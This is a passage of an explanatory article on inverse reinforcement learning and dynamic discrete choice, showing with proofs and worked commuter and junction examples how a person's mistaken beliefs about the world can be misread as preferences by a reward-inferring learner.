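# Ambiguity between mistaken world models and rewards in inverse reinforcement learning

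## How rewards are inferred from behaviour, and where beliefs enter

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what someone wants by watching what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes down a numerical reward and a machine searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it. IRL instead starts with observed behaviour and infers the reward. Engineers use it when nobody can write the reward down by hand, as with good driving. Economists use a closely related method to study choices that people make over time. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of both fields, reports that the largest published application of IRL is a model of route preferences that engineers fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips.

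For example, a commuter who is new to a town can drive home over a bridge or take the longer ring road, and most evenings she takes the ring road. She may like it for the view or the steady speed. Or she may much prefer to be home early but wrongly believe that traffic usually blocks the bridge. Her record of turns looks the same in both cases, but a traffic report would be useful to her only in the second.

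The commuter is the *demonstrator*, the person or agent whose behaviour someone observes. The algorithm or observer that infers her reward is the *learner*.

### Planning forwards

IRL models decision-making as a Markov decision process, which proceeds in steps. At each step the demonstrator is in a *state* s (at the fork, on the bridge, at home) and picks an *action* a. She receives a *reward* r(s, a), a number that represents what she wants at that moment, and then moves to a next state s′. The *dynamics* T(s′ | s, a) are the probabilities of each next state, given the current state and action. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less. A *policy* π(a | s) is the probability of each action in each state. The *value function* V(s) is the expected sum of discounted future rewards from state s.

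Much of the theory assumes a demonstrator who chooses well but not perfectly. In the set-up of Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, with the letters slightly changed, three equations describe her:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summing over next states s′

V(s) = λ log Σ exp( Q(s, a) / λ ), summing over actions a

π(a | s) = exp( ( Q(s, a) − V(s) ) / λ )

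Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next states. The equation for V(s) combines the values of all the actions in a state into one number, and together with the definition of Q it forms the *soft Bellman equation*. In the older, "hard" version, that number is the value of the best action. The soft version instead uses the logarithm of summed exponentials, which is a smoothed maximum. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) shows that, for λ = 1, this smoothed maximum is never below the true maximum and never exceeds it by more than the logarithm of the number of actions. V and Q each appear in the other's equation, so one has to solve for them together, and because γ is below 1 there is exactly one solution.

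The equation for π is the *softmax* policy. Better actions get higher probabilities, in proportion to the exponential of their worth divided by λ, and every action keeps some chance. A demonstrator who follows it is *soft-optimal*. The number λ sets how loosely she chooses: a large λ flattens the probabilities towards an even spread, and as λ shrinks towards zero she takes the best action every time. (Strictly, the soft value also contains a bonus for randomness, of size λ times the entropy of the policy, which is a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices.)

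To illustrate the equations with made-up numbers for the fork, let λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, and let neither turn give any immediate reward. A clear bridge has value 10, a blocked bridge 0, and the ring road 5. Traffic actually blocks the bridge one evening in ten, so the bridge's expected value is 9. Turning on to the bridge is then worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, and turning on to the ring road is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. A soft-optimal driver who knows all this takes the ring road about 3% of the time.

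### Where the belief enters

The commuter has no access to T. When she plans, the probabilities inside the sum are her own. Write B(s′ | s, a) for her *believed dynamics*, the probabilities of the next state on which she plans, and the worth of an action becomes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ B(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Her belief enters the equations only at this point, but the V on the right comes from the same equations, so it also depends on her beliefs about every later step. The true dynamics still determine which states her actions lead to, while her choice of actions depends on the dynamics she believes in.

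Suppose she thinks that traffic blocks the bridge six evenings in ten. The bridge is now worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 to her against 4.5 for the ring road, and she takes the ring road 71% of the time. A learner that assumes the true probability, one in ten, cannot explain the 71% with the rewards above, so it has to change them. It can reproduce the 71% exactly by attributing to her either of two preferences she does not have: a liking for the ring road worth 4.5 every time she turns on to it, or a dread of traffic jams that lowers the value of a blocked bridge from 0 to −50.

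Using T in place of B assumes that the believed and true dynamics are the same. This is the *accurate-belief assumption*, which economists call rational expectations. Rawat and Rust describe it as "a strong identifying assumption". A quantity is *identified* if the data, given the assumptions, determine it uniquely (sometimes only up to an added constant). Machine learning papers often make the assumption without naming it. Ramachandran and Amir, who introduced a Bayesian form of IRL in 2007, define the task as learning the reward "given the dynamics of the system" and the behaviour of an expert, with no separate term for what the expert believes the dynamics to be.

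Cao and colleagues spell out the step that most work leaves implicit. Their learner watches a long run of behaviour and counts how often each action in each state leads to each next state. With enough data, these frequencies converge on the transition probabilities T. The learner then uses the same T in the demonstrator's planning equation. Counting transitions is a good way to learn how the environment works, but it gives no information about how the demonstrator believes it works.

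A policy therefore depends on the reward, the believed dynamics and the way of choosing. The way of choosing covers everything that turns wants and beliefs into action, such as how sharply the demonstrator favours better options. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find that most IRL algorithms assume one of three ways of choosing: the demonstrator is exactly optimal, soft-optimal in the sense above (which they call maximum causal entropy), or "Boltzmann-rational", applying the softmax to the action values from the hard Bellman equation. People fit none of these exactly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study the harder case where the learner does not know how rational the demonstrator is, and argue that observing her policy cannot determine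 this. The equations here hold the way of choosing fixed, so only the reward and the believed dynamics can vary, and a change in one can compensate for a change in the other.

### Two fields, nearly one model

The usual starting point in machine learning is *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), which defines the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Ng and Russell suggested using it to teach machines a skill from examples and to find out what reward a natural system is optimising.

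Economists had been solving much the same problem since the 1980s under the name of dynamic discrete choice. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, studied Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, Zurcher could keep or replace each bus's engine. The state was the mileage since the last replacement, and the reward was minus the cost, which was the price of a new engine if he replaced it, or running costs and the risk of a breakdown if he kept it. From ten years of monthly records on 104 buses, Rust worked back to the costs that would make Zurcher's decisions optimal, which he describes in a footnote as solving the "inverse" problem.

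Rust's model assumes accurate beliefs by using one set of mileage probabilities both to describe how the odometers actually moved and to represent what Zurcher expected when he decided whether to replace an engine. If he had expected the buses to accumulate miles faster than they did, that error would have distorted the estimated costs. Rust gave reasons for trusting Zurcher's judgement: he had more than twenty years' experience, plenty of time to learn, and a job to keep. That is a fair defence for someone who sees the odometer readings month after month, but it would be much weaker for someone choosing a degree or a pension, who decides once and learns the outcome decades later.

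The two fields explain random-looking choice differently. Rust's decision-maker always takes the best option, but each option's value includes a private shock that changes every month and that the observer never sees. The IRL version has no shocks, and the demonstrator randomises because of the entropy bonus. Kang proves that if the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, and the scales match, the two accounts lead to the same soft Bellman equation, the same softmax policy and the same probabilities for everything an observer could record, so no amount of data on states and actions can distinguish them. This hardly matters for inferring rewards, since r is the same in both.

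### What stays ambiguous when beliefs are accurate

Even if the commuter's beliefs are right and the learner knows it, the learner still cannot identify the reward, because a large set of rewards makes the observed policy optimal. Ng and Russell called this "degeneracy", and it is separate from the ambiguity about beliefs.

If the learner assumes an exactly optimal demonstrator, a reward that is the same everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every action optimal. Under soft optimality, it fits only behaviour that picks all actions equally often. The learner still cannot detect a constant c added to every reward, because this raises every value by c / (1 − γ) and leaves the differences between actions, and therefore the policy, unchanged.

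The scale of the rewards is uncertain too. Doubling all the rewards does not change the behaviour of an exactly optimal demonstrator. It makes a soft-optimal demonstrator favour higher-value actions more strongly if λ stays the same, but doubling λ as well leaves the policy unchanged. A learner who does not know λ therefore cannot tell a demonstrator with strong preferences who chooses loosely from one with weak preferences who chooses carefully.

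The ambiguity that matters most for the proofs is *potential shaping*. Pick any function h of the state, called a potential, and change the reward to

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s)

The modified reward adds a discounted h when the demonstrator enters a state and subtracts h when it leaves. Over a whole trajectory these terms cancel in pairs, leaving only −h at the starting state, which no action can alter. In the soft Bellman equation, the new value function is V(s) − h(s), and the value of every action in state s shifts by the same amount, −h(s), so the softmax probabilities do not change. A constant shift of the reward is the special case in which h is constant.

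Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies of an exactly optimal agent. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises every change to the reward that preserves these policies, and also covers maximum causal entropy policies. Cao and colleagues prove that shaping is the only ambiguity left when the demonstrator is soft-optimal and λ, γ and the dynamics are known.

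Shaping can change the reward substantially. If the shaping function h equals the value function V, the shaped reward for each action is λ times the logarithm of its probability. Rawat and Rust give this as an example of a trivial estimate that fits the behaviour perfectly. It relabels the policy as a reward, so every state has value zero and the foresight in the original problem looks like immediate preference.

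Skalse and Abate show that, under standard models of how an agent chooses, this ambiguity is harmless if the learnt reward is used in the environment it came from, but the reward is not guaranteed to carry over to a new one. This is because the formula for r′ averages over next states using one particular T, so the changes it makes to the reward cancel only under that T. If the town widens the bridge, two rewards that fitted the commuter's old behaviour equally well can predict different behaviour afterwards. Her reaction to the change is also evidence about which reward was hers, so demonstrations in several environments can narrow the set of possible rewards.

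Beliefs also matter here because the shaping formula depends on transition probabilities. The shaping terms have to cancel in the demonstrator's own planning, so if her beliefs are mistaken, the formula must use B rather than T. A learner who uses T searches a family of rewards that may not contain hers.

In a world with 10 states and 4 actions, a policy provides 30 free numbers, three per state, because the probabilities in each state must sum to one. The reward has 40 unknowns. The difference of 10, one per state, is the freedom to choose h, as Cao and colleagues note in general form. If the believed dynamics are also unknown, they add 10 × 4 × 9 = 360 unknowns, while the policy still provides only 30 numbers.

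## Proofs that some reward fits any behaviour under any believed dynamics

A system of equations with more unknowns than observed numbers can still have no solution, because the equations can contradict each other. For soft-optimal demonstrators, Cao and colleagues prove that a solution exists. Their Theorem 1 gives a formula for a reward that exactly fits any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability.

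### The theorem and its proof

Take any policy π with positive probabilities, any discount factor γ from 0 up to but not including 1, and any function v that assigns a number to each state. Exactly one reward makes π the soft-optimal policy and v its value function:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′), summing over next states s′

The first term gives more reward to actions the demonstrator takes more often. The other two are shaping terms of the kind described above. They add v(s) and subtract the discounted average of v at the next state.

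To check the formula, suppose for a moment that the value function really is v. The value of an action is its reward plus the discounted average of v at the next state. That average cancels the last term of the formula and leaves

Q(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s)

For each action, exp(Q(s, a)/λ) equals exp(v(s)/λ) π(a | s). The probabilities π(a | s) sum to 1, so summing over actions gives exp(v(s)/λ). The soft value of state s is therefore v(s), as supposed, and the softmax policy, exp((Q − v)/λ), is π.

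It remains to show that this reward has no other value function. Call the true one V, and let g(s) = (V(s) − v(s))/λ be the scaled gap between the two. Putting the reward into the soft Bellman equation gives

exp( g(s) ) = Σ π(a | s) exp( γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) g(s′) ), with the outer sum over actions

Cao and colleagues finish with Jensen's inequality, but a simpler bound is enough. The inner sum is an average of g over next states, so it lies between the smallest and largest values of g. The outer sum is also an average, so in every state g(s) lies between γ times the smallest value of g and γ times the largest. In the state where g is smallest, this means that the smallest value is at least γ times itself, so it cannot be negative when γ is below 1. In the same way, the largest value cannot be positive. So g is zero everywhere and V equals v. The reward is unique because, given π and v, the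 equation for the policy has only one solution for r.

The argument holds even if the behaviour does not come from planning. If a person turns left out of habit, or chooses turns by rolling a die, some reward still makes those turns soft-optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that this reward is well defined even when the demonstrator does not choose as the model assumes, but that it may not be her actual reward.

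### The believed dynamics are free

The proof uses very little about T: its entries are probabilities, so a sum weighted by T is an average. It never uses the fact that T describes the actual world. Any believed dynamics B can therefore take its place, and the formula becomes

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ B(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

So a learner can attribute any beliefs to the commuter, for instance that traffic always blocks the bridge or that it never does, and some reward will reproduce her turns exactly. Watching her for longer in the same town will not rule out those beliefs. The learner can also assume any discount factor, since the theorem holds for each value of γ.

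Economists have a matching result. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018) credits Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar with a 2002 proposition which implies that data on choices and states cannot falsify dynamic discrete choice models unless the analyst adds "exclusion restrictions". Such a restriction assumes that some variable affects the future but not today's payoff. For example, one study of game consoles assumed that the expected quality of future releases affects a buyer's expected future payoff but not her current one. Since the variable is what buyers expect, this kind of restriction involves an assumption about beliefs.

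The formula is simplest when v = 0. Both shaping terms vanish, and the dynamics with them, leaving the relabelled policy from the previous section, λ log π(a | s). van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, single out this reward as a particularly simple member of the set of fitting rewards. For the commuter who takes the ring road 71% of the time, with λ = 1, it assigns −0.34 to the ring road and −1.24 to the bridge. Both rewards are negative, but every state has value zero because the entropy bonus exactly offsets the average loss. A demonstrator with this reward gains nothing by being in a different state, so her beliefs about where actions lead don't affect her choices. The same log-policy reward therefore fits under all believed dynamics. Adding a constant preserves this property, but if v varies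 between states, the fitting reward depends on B.

The logarithm fails for a deterministic policy because some actions have probability zero, where it is undefined. If the demonstrator is exactly optimal, we can instead use a simpler reward that gives 1 for the observed action in each state and 0 for every other action. Following the policy then earns 1 at every step, the maximum possible. With γ = 0.9 the total is 10, and a single departure at the start lowers it to 9. The demonstrator can earn 1 in any state, so this result also holds whatever she believes about the dynamics.

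In the world with 10 states and 4 actions, the policy's 30 numbers leave 370 of the 400 unknown rewards and beliefs free. By the theorem, the believed dynamics account for 360 of these and the function v for the other 10, and choosing both fixes the reward. (Rawat and Rust count beliefs as the number of states squared times the number of actions, which would give 400 here, because they do not adjust for probabilities having to sum to one.) The imbalance grows with the size of the world. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 300 policy numbers, 400 rewards and 39,600 belief parameters. More data on the same person in the same environment make the estimates of the policy's numbers more precise but add no new numbers.

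### Three accounts of one junction

A small example shows how ordinary the competing explanations can be. A person comes to a junction and turns left 80% of the time. Either road may or may not bring her to a café. The true chance is 0.5 by the left road and 0.9 by the right. Let λ = 1, and ignore discounting, since the trip is over after one decision. (The theorem as stated needs γ below 1 because its horizon is infinite. For problems that end after a fixed number of steps, Cao and colleagues derive the same formula with a known final reward, and *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates it with a final value of zero.)

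Under the softmax rule, odds of 80 to 20 mean that the left turn is worth log 4 = 1.39 more to her than the right turn. That is all the behaviour reveals. The difference has two possible sources, a liking for the left road itself and the café:

liking for the left road + worth of the café × (believed chance by left − believed chance by right) = 1.39

The equation has three unknowns, and at least three different accounts satisfy it. The second-to-last column of the table gives the share of left turns each account predicts if she learns the true chances, and the last column gives the share if she knows the café has closed.

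| Account | Liking for left road | Worth of café | Believed chance, left minus right | Left turns once she knows the true chances | Left turns once the café closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes the left road | 2.99 | 4 | −0.40 (accurate) | 80% | 95% |
| Misjudges the roads | 0 | 4 | +0.35 | 17% | 50% |
| Avoids the café | 0 | −3.47 | −0.40 (accurate) | 80% | 50% |

In the first account, she knows that the right road is the better way to the café. The café is worth 4 to her, which counts 1.6 against turning left, so her liking for the left road must be 2.99 to leave a net 1.39 in favour of turning left. In the second, she has no preference between the roads and wants to reach the café, but thinks the left road is more likely to get her there, say 0.85 against 0.5. In the third, she knows the roads, does not care which she takes and would rather not end up at the café. These explanations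 can also be combined. For example, a liking of 1 for the left road, a café worth 4 and a belief that left is better by about 0.10 give the same 80%.

How best to help her depends on which account is true. Driving her to the café is a favour under the first two accounts and an annoyance under the third. Telling her the true chances helps only under the second. Judging by the table, we could tell the accounts apart by changing something and watching her again. Cao and colleagues prove that a learner can identify the reward up to a constant from behaviour in two sufficiently different environments, if it knows the dynamics on which the demonstrator plans.

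### Why beliefs are less flexible than rewards

Whatever beliefs a learner attributes to the agent, it can fit any policy with positive action probabilities by choosing a suitable reward. If it instead fixes the reward, many policies cannot be explained by any beliefs.

The clearest case is a constant reward, where every action in every state gives the same reward c. Every state then has the same soft value, (c + λ log n)/(1 − γ), where n is the number of actions. Believed dynamics only determine how the demonstrator weights the values of next states when averaging them, and if those values are identical, the weights don't change the average. All actions therefore have equal value to her, so she picks each equally often, and no mistaken belief about the dynamics could make her turn left 80% of the time.

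The reason is that the reward can add a number of any size to the value of each action separately, while a belief only sets the weights in an average of next-state values. That average must lie within the range of those values. So if the largest and smallest rewards differ by R, the values of any two states, or of any two actions in the same state, differ by at most R/(1 − γ). The odds of one action against another therefore never exceed exp( R / (λ(1 − γ)) ), whatever the demonstrator believes.

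At the junction, the difference between the chances she assigns to reaching the café by each road must lie between −1 and 1. If she has no preference between the roads and the café is worth 1 to her, she turns left only 73% of the time, even when she is certain that only the left road leads there. For her beliefs alone to explain turning left 80% of the time, the café must be worth at least 1.39 to her, or at most −1.39.

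Behaviour in a single environment cannot refute a hypothesis that specifies a person's beliefs but leaves her reward unrestricted. The assumption that her beliefs are accurate is a hypothesis of this kind when any reward is allowed, so a learner that makes it will fit her behaviour perfectly whether or not it is true. Behaviour can, however, refute a hypothesis that specifies her reward and leaves only her beliefs open.

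### Whether log-policy rewards are trivial

A sceptic could reply that the theorem proves little, because the log-policy reward only relabels the behaviour. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) makes this objection precise by proving that a standard form of IRL over a set of log-policy rewards is equivalent to fitting the corresponding policies directly by maximum likelihood, which is plain imitation. On this view, it is no more troubling that a degenerate reward can fit any behaviour than that a curve with enough bends can pass through any set of points.

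The theorem covers every v, not just v = 0, where the complaint is fair. Suppose the commuter's actual value function and beliefs are V and B. A learner who attributes different beliefs to her can still use V in the formula. The resulting reward differs from her real one only for actions where those beliefs and B give different expected values for the next state. Such a reward looks reasonable, as do all three accounts of the junction.

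Log-policy rewards are also common in practice. Cao and colleagues point out that many maximum-entropy methods score a whole trajectory by the exponential of its summed rewards. This amounts to treating the demonstrator as myopic, with action probabilities proportional to the exponential of the immediate reward alone. Kang examines adversarial IRL, a popular method that trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's moves from those of an imitating policy. If training succeeds completely in a world without chance events, the classifier's score recovers the logarithm of the demonstrator's policy. Separating that score into immediate reward and future value requires further assumptions.

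The log-policy reward is still good enough for some purposes. van der Laan and colleagues treat it as a "pseudo-reward" and prove that it gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, as long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same. Shaping adds the same amount to every policy's total reward, so it cancels when two policies are compared. A learner can therefore work out which of two driving styles the demonstrator would prefer without recovering her reward.

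That defence, however, depends on accurate beliefs. The shaping terms in the log-policy reward cancel under the dynamics the demonstrator plans with, and the proof assumes that these are the true dynamics. The person at the junction who misjudges the roads believes the chances are 0.85 and 0.5. Her log-policy reward is −0.22 for left and −1.61 for right, so it ranks "always left" above "always right" by 1.39, which matches her own estimate of what the roads are worth. At the true chances, though, the left road brings her 2 on average and the right road 3.6, so an adviser who used the log-policy reward to compare them would recommend the wrong road.

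### What restrictions on the reward remove

If rewards are unrestricted, some reward fits any behaviour under any believed dynamics. The usual restrictions on rewards reduce this ambiguity when the believed dynamics are given, but none of them removes it when the beliefs are unknown.

One option is to require the reward to be a weighted sum of a few measured features, such as travel time and tolls. With five weights and 30 numbers from the policy, most policies fit no such reward exactly, and the log-policy reward usually can't be written in this form. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the squared error in the weights, suitably measured, then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Their guarantee also covers demonstrators whom no reward in the class fits, but the error is then measured from the best-fitting weights, which may not reflect what the demonstrator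 cares about. A learner that is wrong about the demonstrator's beliefs would therefore converge quickly to the wrong weights.

If the beliefs are free as well, there are 365 unknowns against 30. At the junction, suppose the learner allows the café as the only feature. This rules out the explanation that she likes the left road and leaves the other two. If the learner also assumes that her beliefs are accurate, this leaves only the explanation that she avoids the café, which is the least plausible of the three, even though the restriction is plausible and the assumption is standard.

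Another option is to let the reward depend on the state but not on the action. Cao and colleagues show that a state-only reward fits a policy under given dynamics only if some v satisfies, for every state s and action a,

λ log( π(a | s) / π(a₀ | s) ) = γ Σ ( T(s′ | s, a) − T(s′ | s, a₀) ) v(s′)

where a₀ is an arbitrary reference action. That makes 30 equations in 10 unknowns, so most policies fail the test. If a policy passes, the reward may or may not be unique up to a constant, depending on the dynamics. For example, if every action in a morning state leads to an evening state and every action in an evening state leads to a morning state, adding c to all morning rewards and subtracting c/γ from all evening rewards changes no decision.

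If the believed dynamics can also be chosen freely, the test no longer rules out any policy with positive probabilities. Every such policy fits some state-only reward combined with some beliefs, as long as γ is above zero and there are at least two states. To prove this, choose a v that is very high in one state and very low in another. For each state and action, let the demonstrator believe that she will land in one of these two states, with odds set so that the discounted average of v equals λ log π(a | s) plus a number that depends only on s. Such odds always exist if the two values are far enough apart. The action-dependent parts of the formula then cancel, leaving a state-only reward. The limit from the constant-reward case does not prevent this, because the learner can still make the rewards as large as the beliefs require.

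If the reward stays the same over time, a deadline can help identify it, because the demonstrator's policy changes as the end approaches and each remaining step supplies 30 new numbers about the same 40 rewards. Cao and colleagues prove that these changing policies determine the reward up to a constant when the final reward is known and the actions move her between states in sufficiently varied ways. If her beliefs about the dynamics are fixed but unknown, there are 400 unknowns, and 14 steps would supply 420 numbers. Counting then no longer guarantees ambiguity, but it doesn't prove that the reward can be identified, and their proof takes the dynamics as known.

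Economists most often fix the reward of one action in each state, called the anchor action. Often it is the option of doing nothing, whose reward they set to zero. Kang gives the proof that this yields a unique reward. Let a* be the anchor action, with reward zero. Its value is then just the discounted average of V at the next state, and by the softmax rule it also equals V(s) + λ log π(a* | s). Setting the two equal gives

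V(s) = γ Σ T(s′ | s, a*) V(s′) − λ log π(a* | s)

This equation contains no unknown rewards and has exactly one solution. We can compute every Q from V and the policy, then subtract the discounted future value from each Q to get every reward. The ten anchors remove the ten degrees of freedom in v. Van der Laan and colleagues generalise the method to let the analyst fix the average reward in each state, under a chosen mix of actions, instead of the reward of a single action.

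Researchers disagree about how much an anchor assumes. Kang calls it "a *normalization*, not a restriction", because the model can still represent any behaviour. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because if the anchored value is wrong, the other rewards will be wrong too, even though the model still fits the behaviour perfectly. Both are right, because an anchor is compatible with every policy, so no one can tell from behaviour that it is wrong.

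The anchor method uses the dynamics twice, in the equation for V and when the learner subtracts future value from Q. Both steps require the probabilities the demonstrator believes, so an anchor leaves one reward for each set of beliefs. If the café is known to be worth 4 and the right road is anchored at zero, the inferred liking for the left road is 1.39 minus 4 times the believed difference in chances (left minus right). This is 2.99 if the demonstrator knows the true chances, 1.39 if she thinks the roads are equally good, and zero if she thinks the left road's chance is higher by 0.35.

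## Proofs of how assuming accurate beliefs turns mistakes into preferences

When a learner assumes the demonstrator's beliefs are accurate, we can also use Cao and colleagues' theorem to work out exactly how the learner's inferred reward differs from the demonstrator's real one.

### The belief-error term

The derivation applies their formula twice to the same policy π. The demonstrator has the reward r, plans with her believed dynamics B and has the value function V, so

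r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ B(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The learner sees the same policy but assumes the true dynamics T. Behaviour does not reveal the value function, so the learner settles on some function w, and its inferred reward is

r̂(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + w(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) w(s′)

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes the policy. With h = V − w, the result is

r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ ( B(s′ | s, a) − T(s′ | s, a) ) V(s′) + [ γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s) ]

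The part in square brackets is ordinary potential shaping, which would be there even if her beliefs were accurate. The middle part, the *belief-error term*, compares the value she expects the next state to have with its actual average value, both according to her own value function.

The term is positive when she overrates an action's results and negative when she underrates them, and the learner interprets it as a liking or dislike for the action itself. The commuter expects the bridge to be worth 4 when its true average is 9, so the term for turning onto the bridge is 0.9 × (4 − 9) = −4.5. A dislike of 4.5 for the bridge has the same effect on her choice as the liking of 4.5 for the ring road that the learner wrongly inferred earlier.

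The formula also explains the invented liking at the junction. The person who misjudges the roads values the café at 4. She believes her chance of reaching it is 0.847 by the left road (0.85 after rounding) and 0.5 by the right, but the true chances are 0.5 and 0.9. The term is (0.847 − 0.5) × 4 = 1.39 for the left road and (0.5 − 0.9) × 4 = −1.60 for the right. Only the difference between them, 2.99, affects her choice, and it equals the liking for the left road in the account where she knows the true chances.

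The term for an action depends on her belief about that action's immediate results. If she knows where an action leads, its term is zero, even if she is wrong about what happens later. A mistake about a later action's results appears in that action's term. Shaping can then move the error from one reward to another. Suppose the learner sets h to 50 on the blocked bridge and to zero everywhere else. This adds 0.9 × 0.1 × 50 = 4.5 to the reward for turning on to the bridge, which cancels the −4.5, and subtracts 50 from the reward for being stuck there. The learner now infers that the commuter is indifferent between the roads but strongly dislikes traffic jams, which is the other false preference that fitted her behaviour.

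Anchoring an action at its correct reward stops the learner from choosing h freely, but it can spread the error. At the junction, 1.60 of the 2.99 comes from her mistake about the anchor action, the right road. In longer problems, h(s) is the expected discounted sum of the anchor's belief-error terms if she took the anchor action at every step from s onwards. A mistake about the anchor in one state can therefore distort the inferred rewards in other states, even those where all her beliefs are correct.

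### How large the distortion is

The belief-error term reduces to harmless shaping exactly when the mistake doesn't change her policy. All the rewards that fit a policy under T differ only by shaping. Her real reward is one of them exactly when it would also lead to that policy under T, that is, when she would have behaved the same way with accurate beliefs. For example, someone at the junction who overestimates both chances by 0.1 adds 0.4 to the value of each road, so her choice doesn't change.

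When a mistake does matter, its effect depends on how much the possible next states differ in value. The belief-error term is at most γ times the share of probability she puts on the wrong next states, times the gap between the highest and lowest state values. With γ = 0.99, that gap can be 100 times R, the range of her rewards. Suppose an action leads either to a state that gives her the highest reward forever or to one that gives her the lowest reward forever, and she overestimates the chance of the good state by one percentage point. The term is then 0.99 × 0.01 × 100R = 0.99R, so her small mistake looks like an immediate reward for the action that is almost as large as the range of her real rewards.

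### Why the error stays hidden

The inferred reward fits the person's behavior perfectly, so new observations of her can expose the error only if her beliefs or circumstances change.

The table compares the person who misjudges the roads with a learner that attributes the liking of 2.99 to her. The learner has the true chances and the right value for the café, and it assumes that she knows the true chances too.

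| What changes | Left turns she makes | Left turns the learner predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 80% |
| She hears the true chances and moves halfway towards them | 47% | 80% |
| She hears the true chances and accepts them | 17% | 80% |
| The café becomes worth 8 to her, and her beliefs stay the same | 94% | 45% |

Once she accepts the true chances, the right road is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 more to her than the left, and the softmax rule gives 17% left turns. The learner predicts no change, because in its model she already knew the chances. In the last row, the learner gets even the direction of the change wrong. A better café makes her more likely to take the road she thinks leads there, but the learner predicts that she will switch from that road, which it infers she likes, to the one that actually leads there.

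Telling the demonstrator the truth is a useful test, but a change in her behaviour is more informative than no change. If her behaviour changes, and the information has not altered what she wants, her beliefs must have been different before. If her behaviour does not change, she may have already known the truth, not believed what she heard, or changed a belief that does not affect her choice.

Cao and colleagues motivate the search for rewards with an argument that the economist Robert Lucas made in 1976. People's decision rules change when government policy changes, so a model that only describes past behaviour can predict badly under a new policy. An analyst who knows what people want can work out their new decisions. This method becomes unreliable when the inferred reward includes a belief-error term, because that term depends on B, T and V, and a change in the environment can alter all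 three. If the driver really liked the left road, that liking would stay the same after the right road was improved, but there is no reason to expect the invented liking to stay at 2.99.

The error also matters if a machine acts on the inferred reward. The left road actually brings her 2 on average and the right road 3.6, so turning left 80% of the time earns her 2.32. An assistant that fully optimises the inferred reward always turns left and earns her 2.00, which is less than she earns by herself or would earn by tossing a coin (2.80). Her noisy choices sometimes put her on the better road by accident, but the assistant treats those right turns as mistakes and eliminates them.

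### No guarantee from nearly accurate beliefs

Skalse and Abate prove that even when a demonstrator's beliefs are almost right, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to be almost right.

Skalse and Abate call a function from rewards to policies a *behavioural model*. Here the learner's model is soft-optimal planning with T, but the data come from soft-optimal planning with B. The learner returns a reward that would lead to the observed policy under its own model. Skalse and Abate call the learner's model *robust* to this mismatch if every reward the learner could return is close enough to the true one, whatever the true reward is. They also require that the learner's model can explain every policy the demonstrator might follow, and that the learner would recover a close enough reward if its model were correct.

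"Close enough" can be defined exactly or approximately. The exact definition requires the learnt reward to have the same optimal policies as the true one. Theorem 62 shows that a learner with the wrong dynamics does not meet this definition for any of the three standard ways of choosing, however small the difference between B and T. This holds whatever environment and discount factor are used to compare the optimal policies.

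By contrast, a mistake about λ only rescales the learnt reward, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Skalse and Abate prove that, for soft-optimal demonstrators, this is the only kind of error that always leaves the whole ranking correct.

The approximate version needs a measure of how far apart two rewards are. Rescaling a reward changes its numbers but not how it ranks policies, so comparing the numbers directly would be misleading. Skalse and Abate use *STARC distance* (standardised reward comparison). They first remove differences that cannot affect the ranking in a given environment, including shaping. They then treat each reward as a list of numbers, scale it to length 1, and take half the straight-line distance between the two lists. (A reward under which all policies are equally good gets length 0.) A distance of 0 means that the two rewards rank all policies the same way, and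 1 means that they rank them in opposite ways.

Theorem 73 shows that a learner with the wrong dynamics cannot guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5, again however small the mistake. For example, in a single state with three actions, a true reward of 1, 0 and 0 is exactly 0.5 away from a learnt reward of 1, 1 and 0. A machine that optimises the learnt reward could choose the second action, which is worth nothing to the demonstrator. By Skalse and Abate's definition, rewards at this distance are at an angle of 60 degrees, although they describe them as "nearly orthogonal". A right angle would give a distance of about 0.71.

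### How a tiny mistake can have a large effect

The proof allows the reward to depend on the next state as well as on the current state and action. The demonstrator averages over next states when she plans, so only the expected reward under her beliefs, B, affects her behaviour. Raising the reward for one next state and lowering it for another leaves her behaviour unchanged if the two changes cancel in expectation under B, even if they don't cancel under the true dynamics, T.

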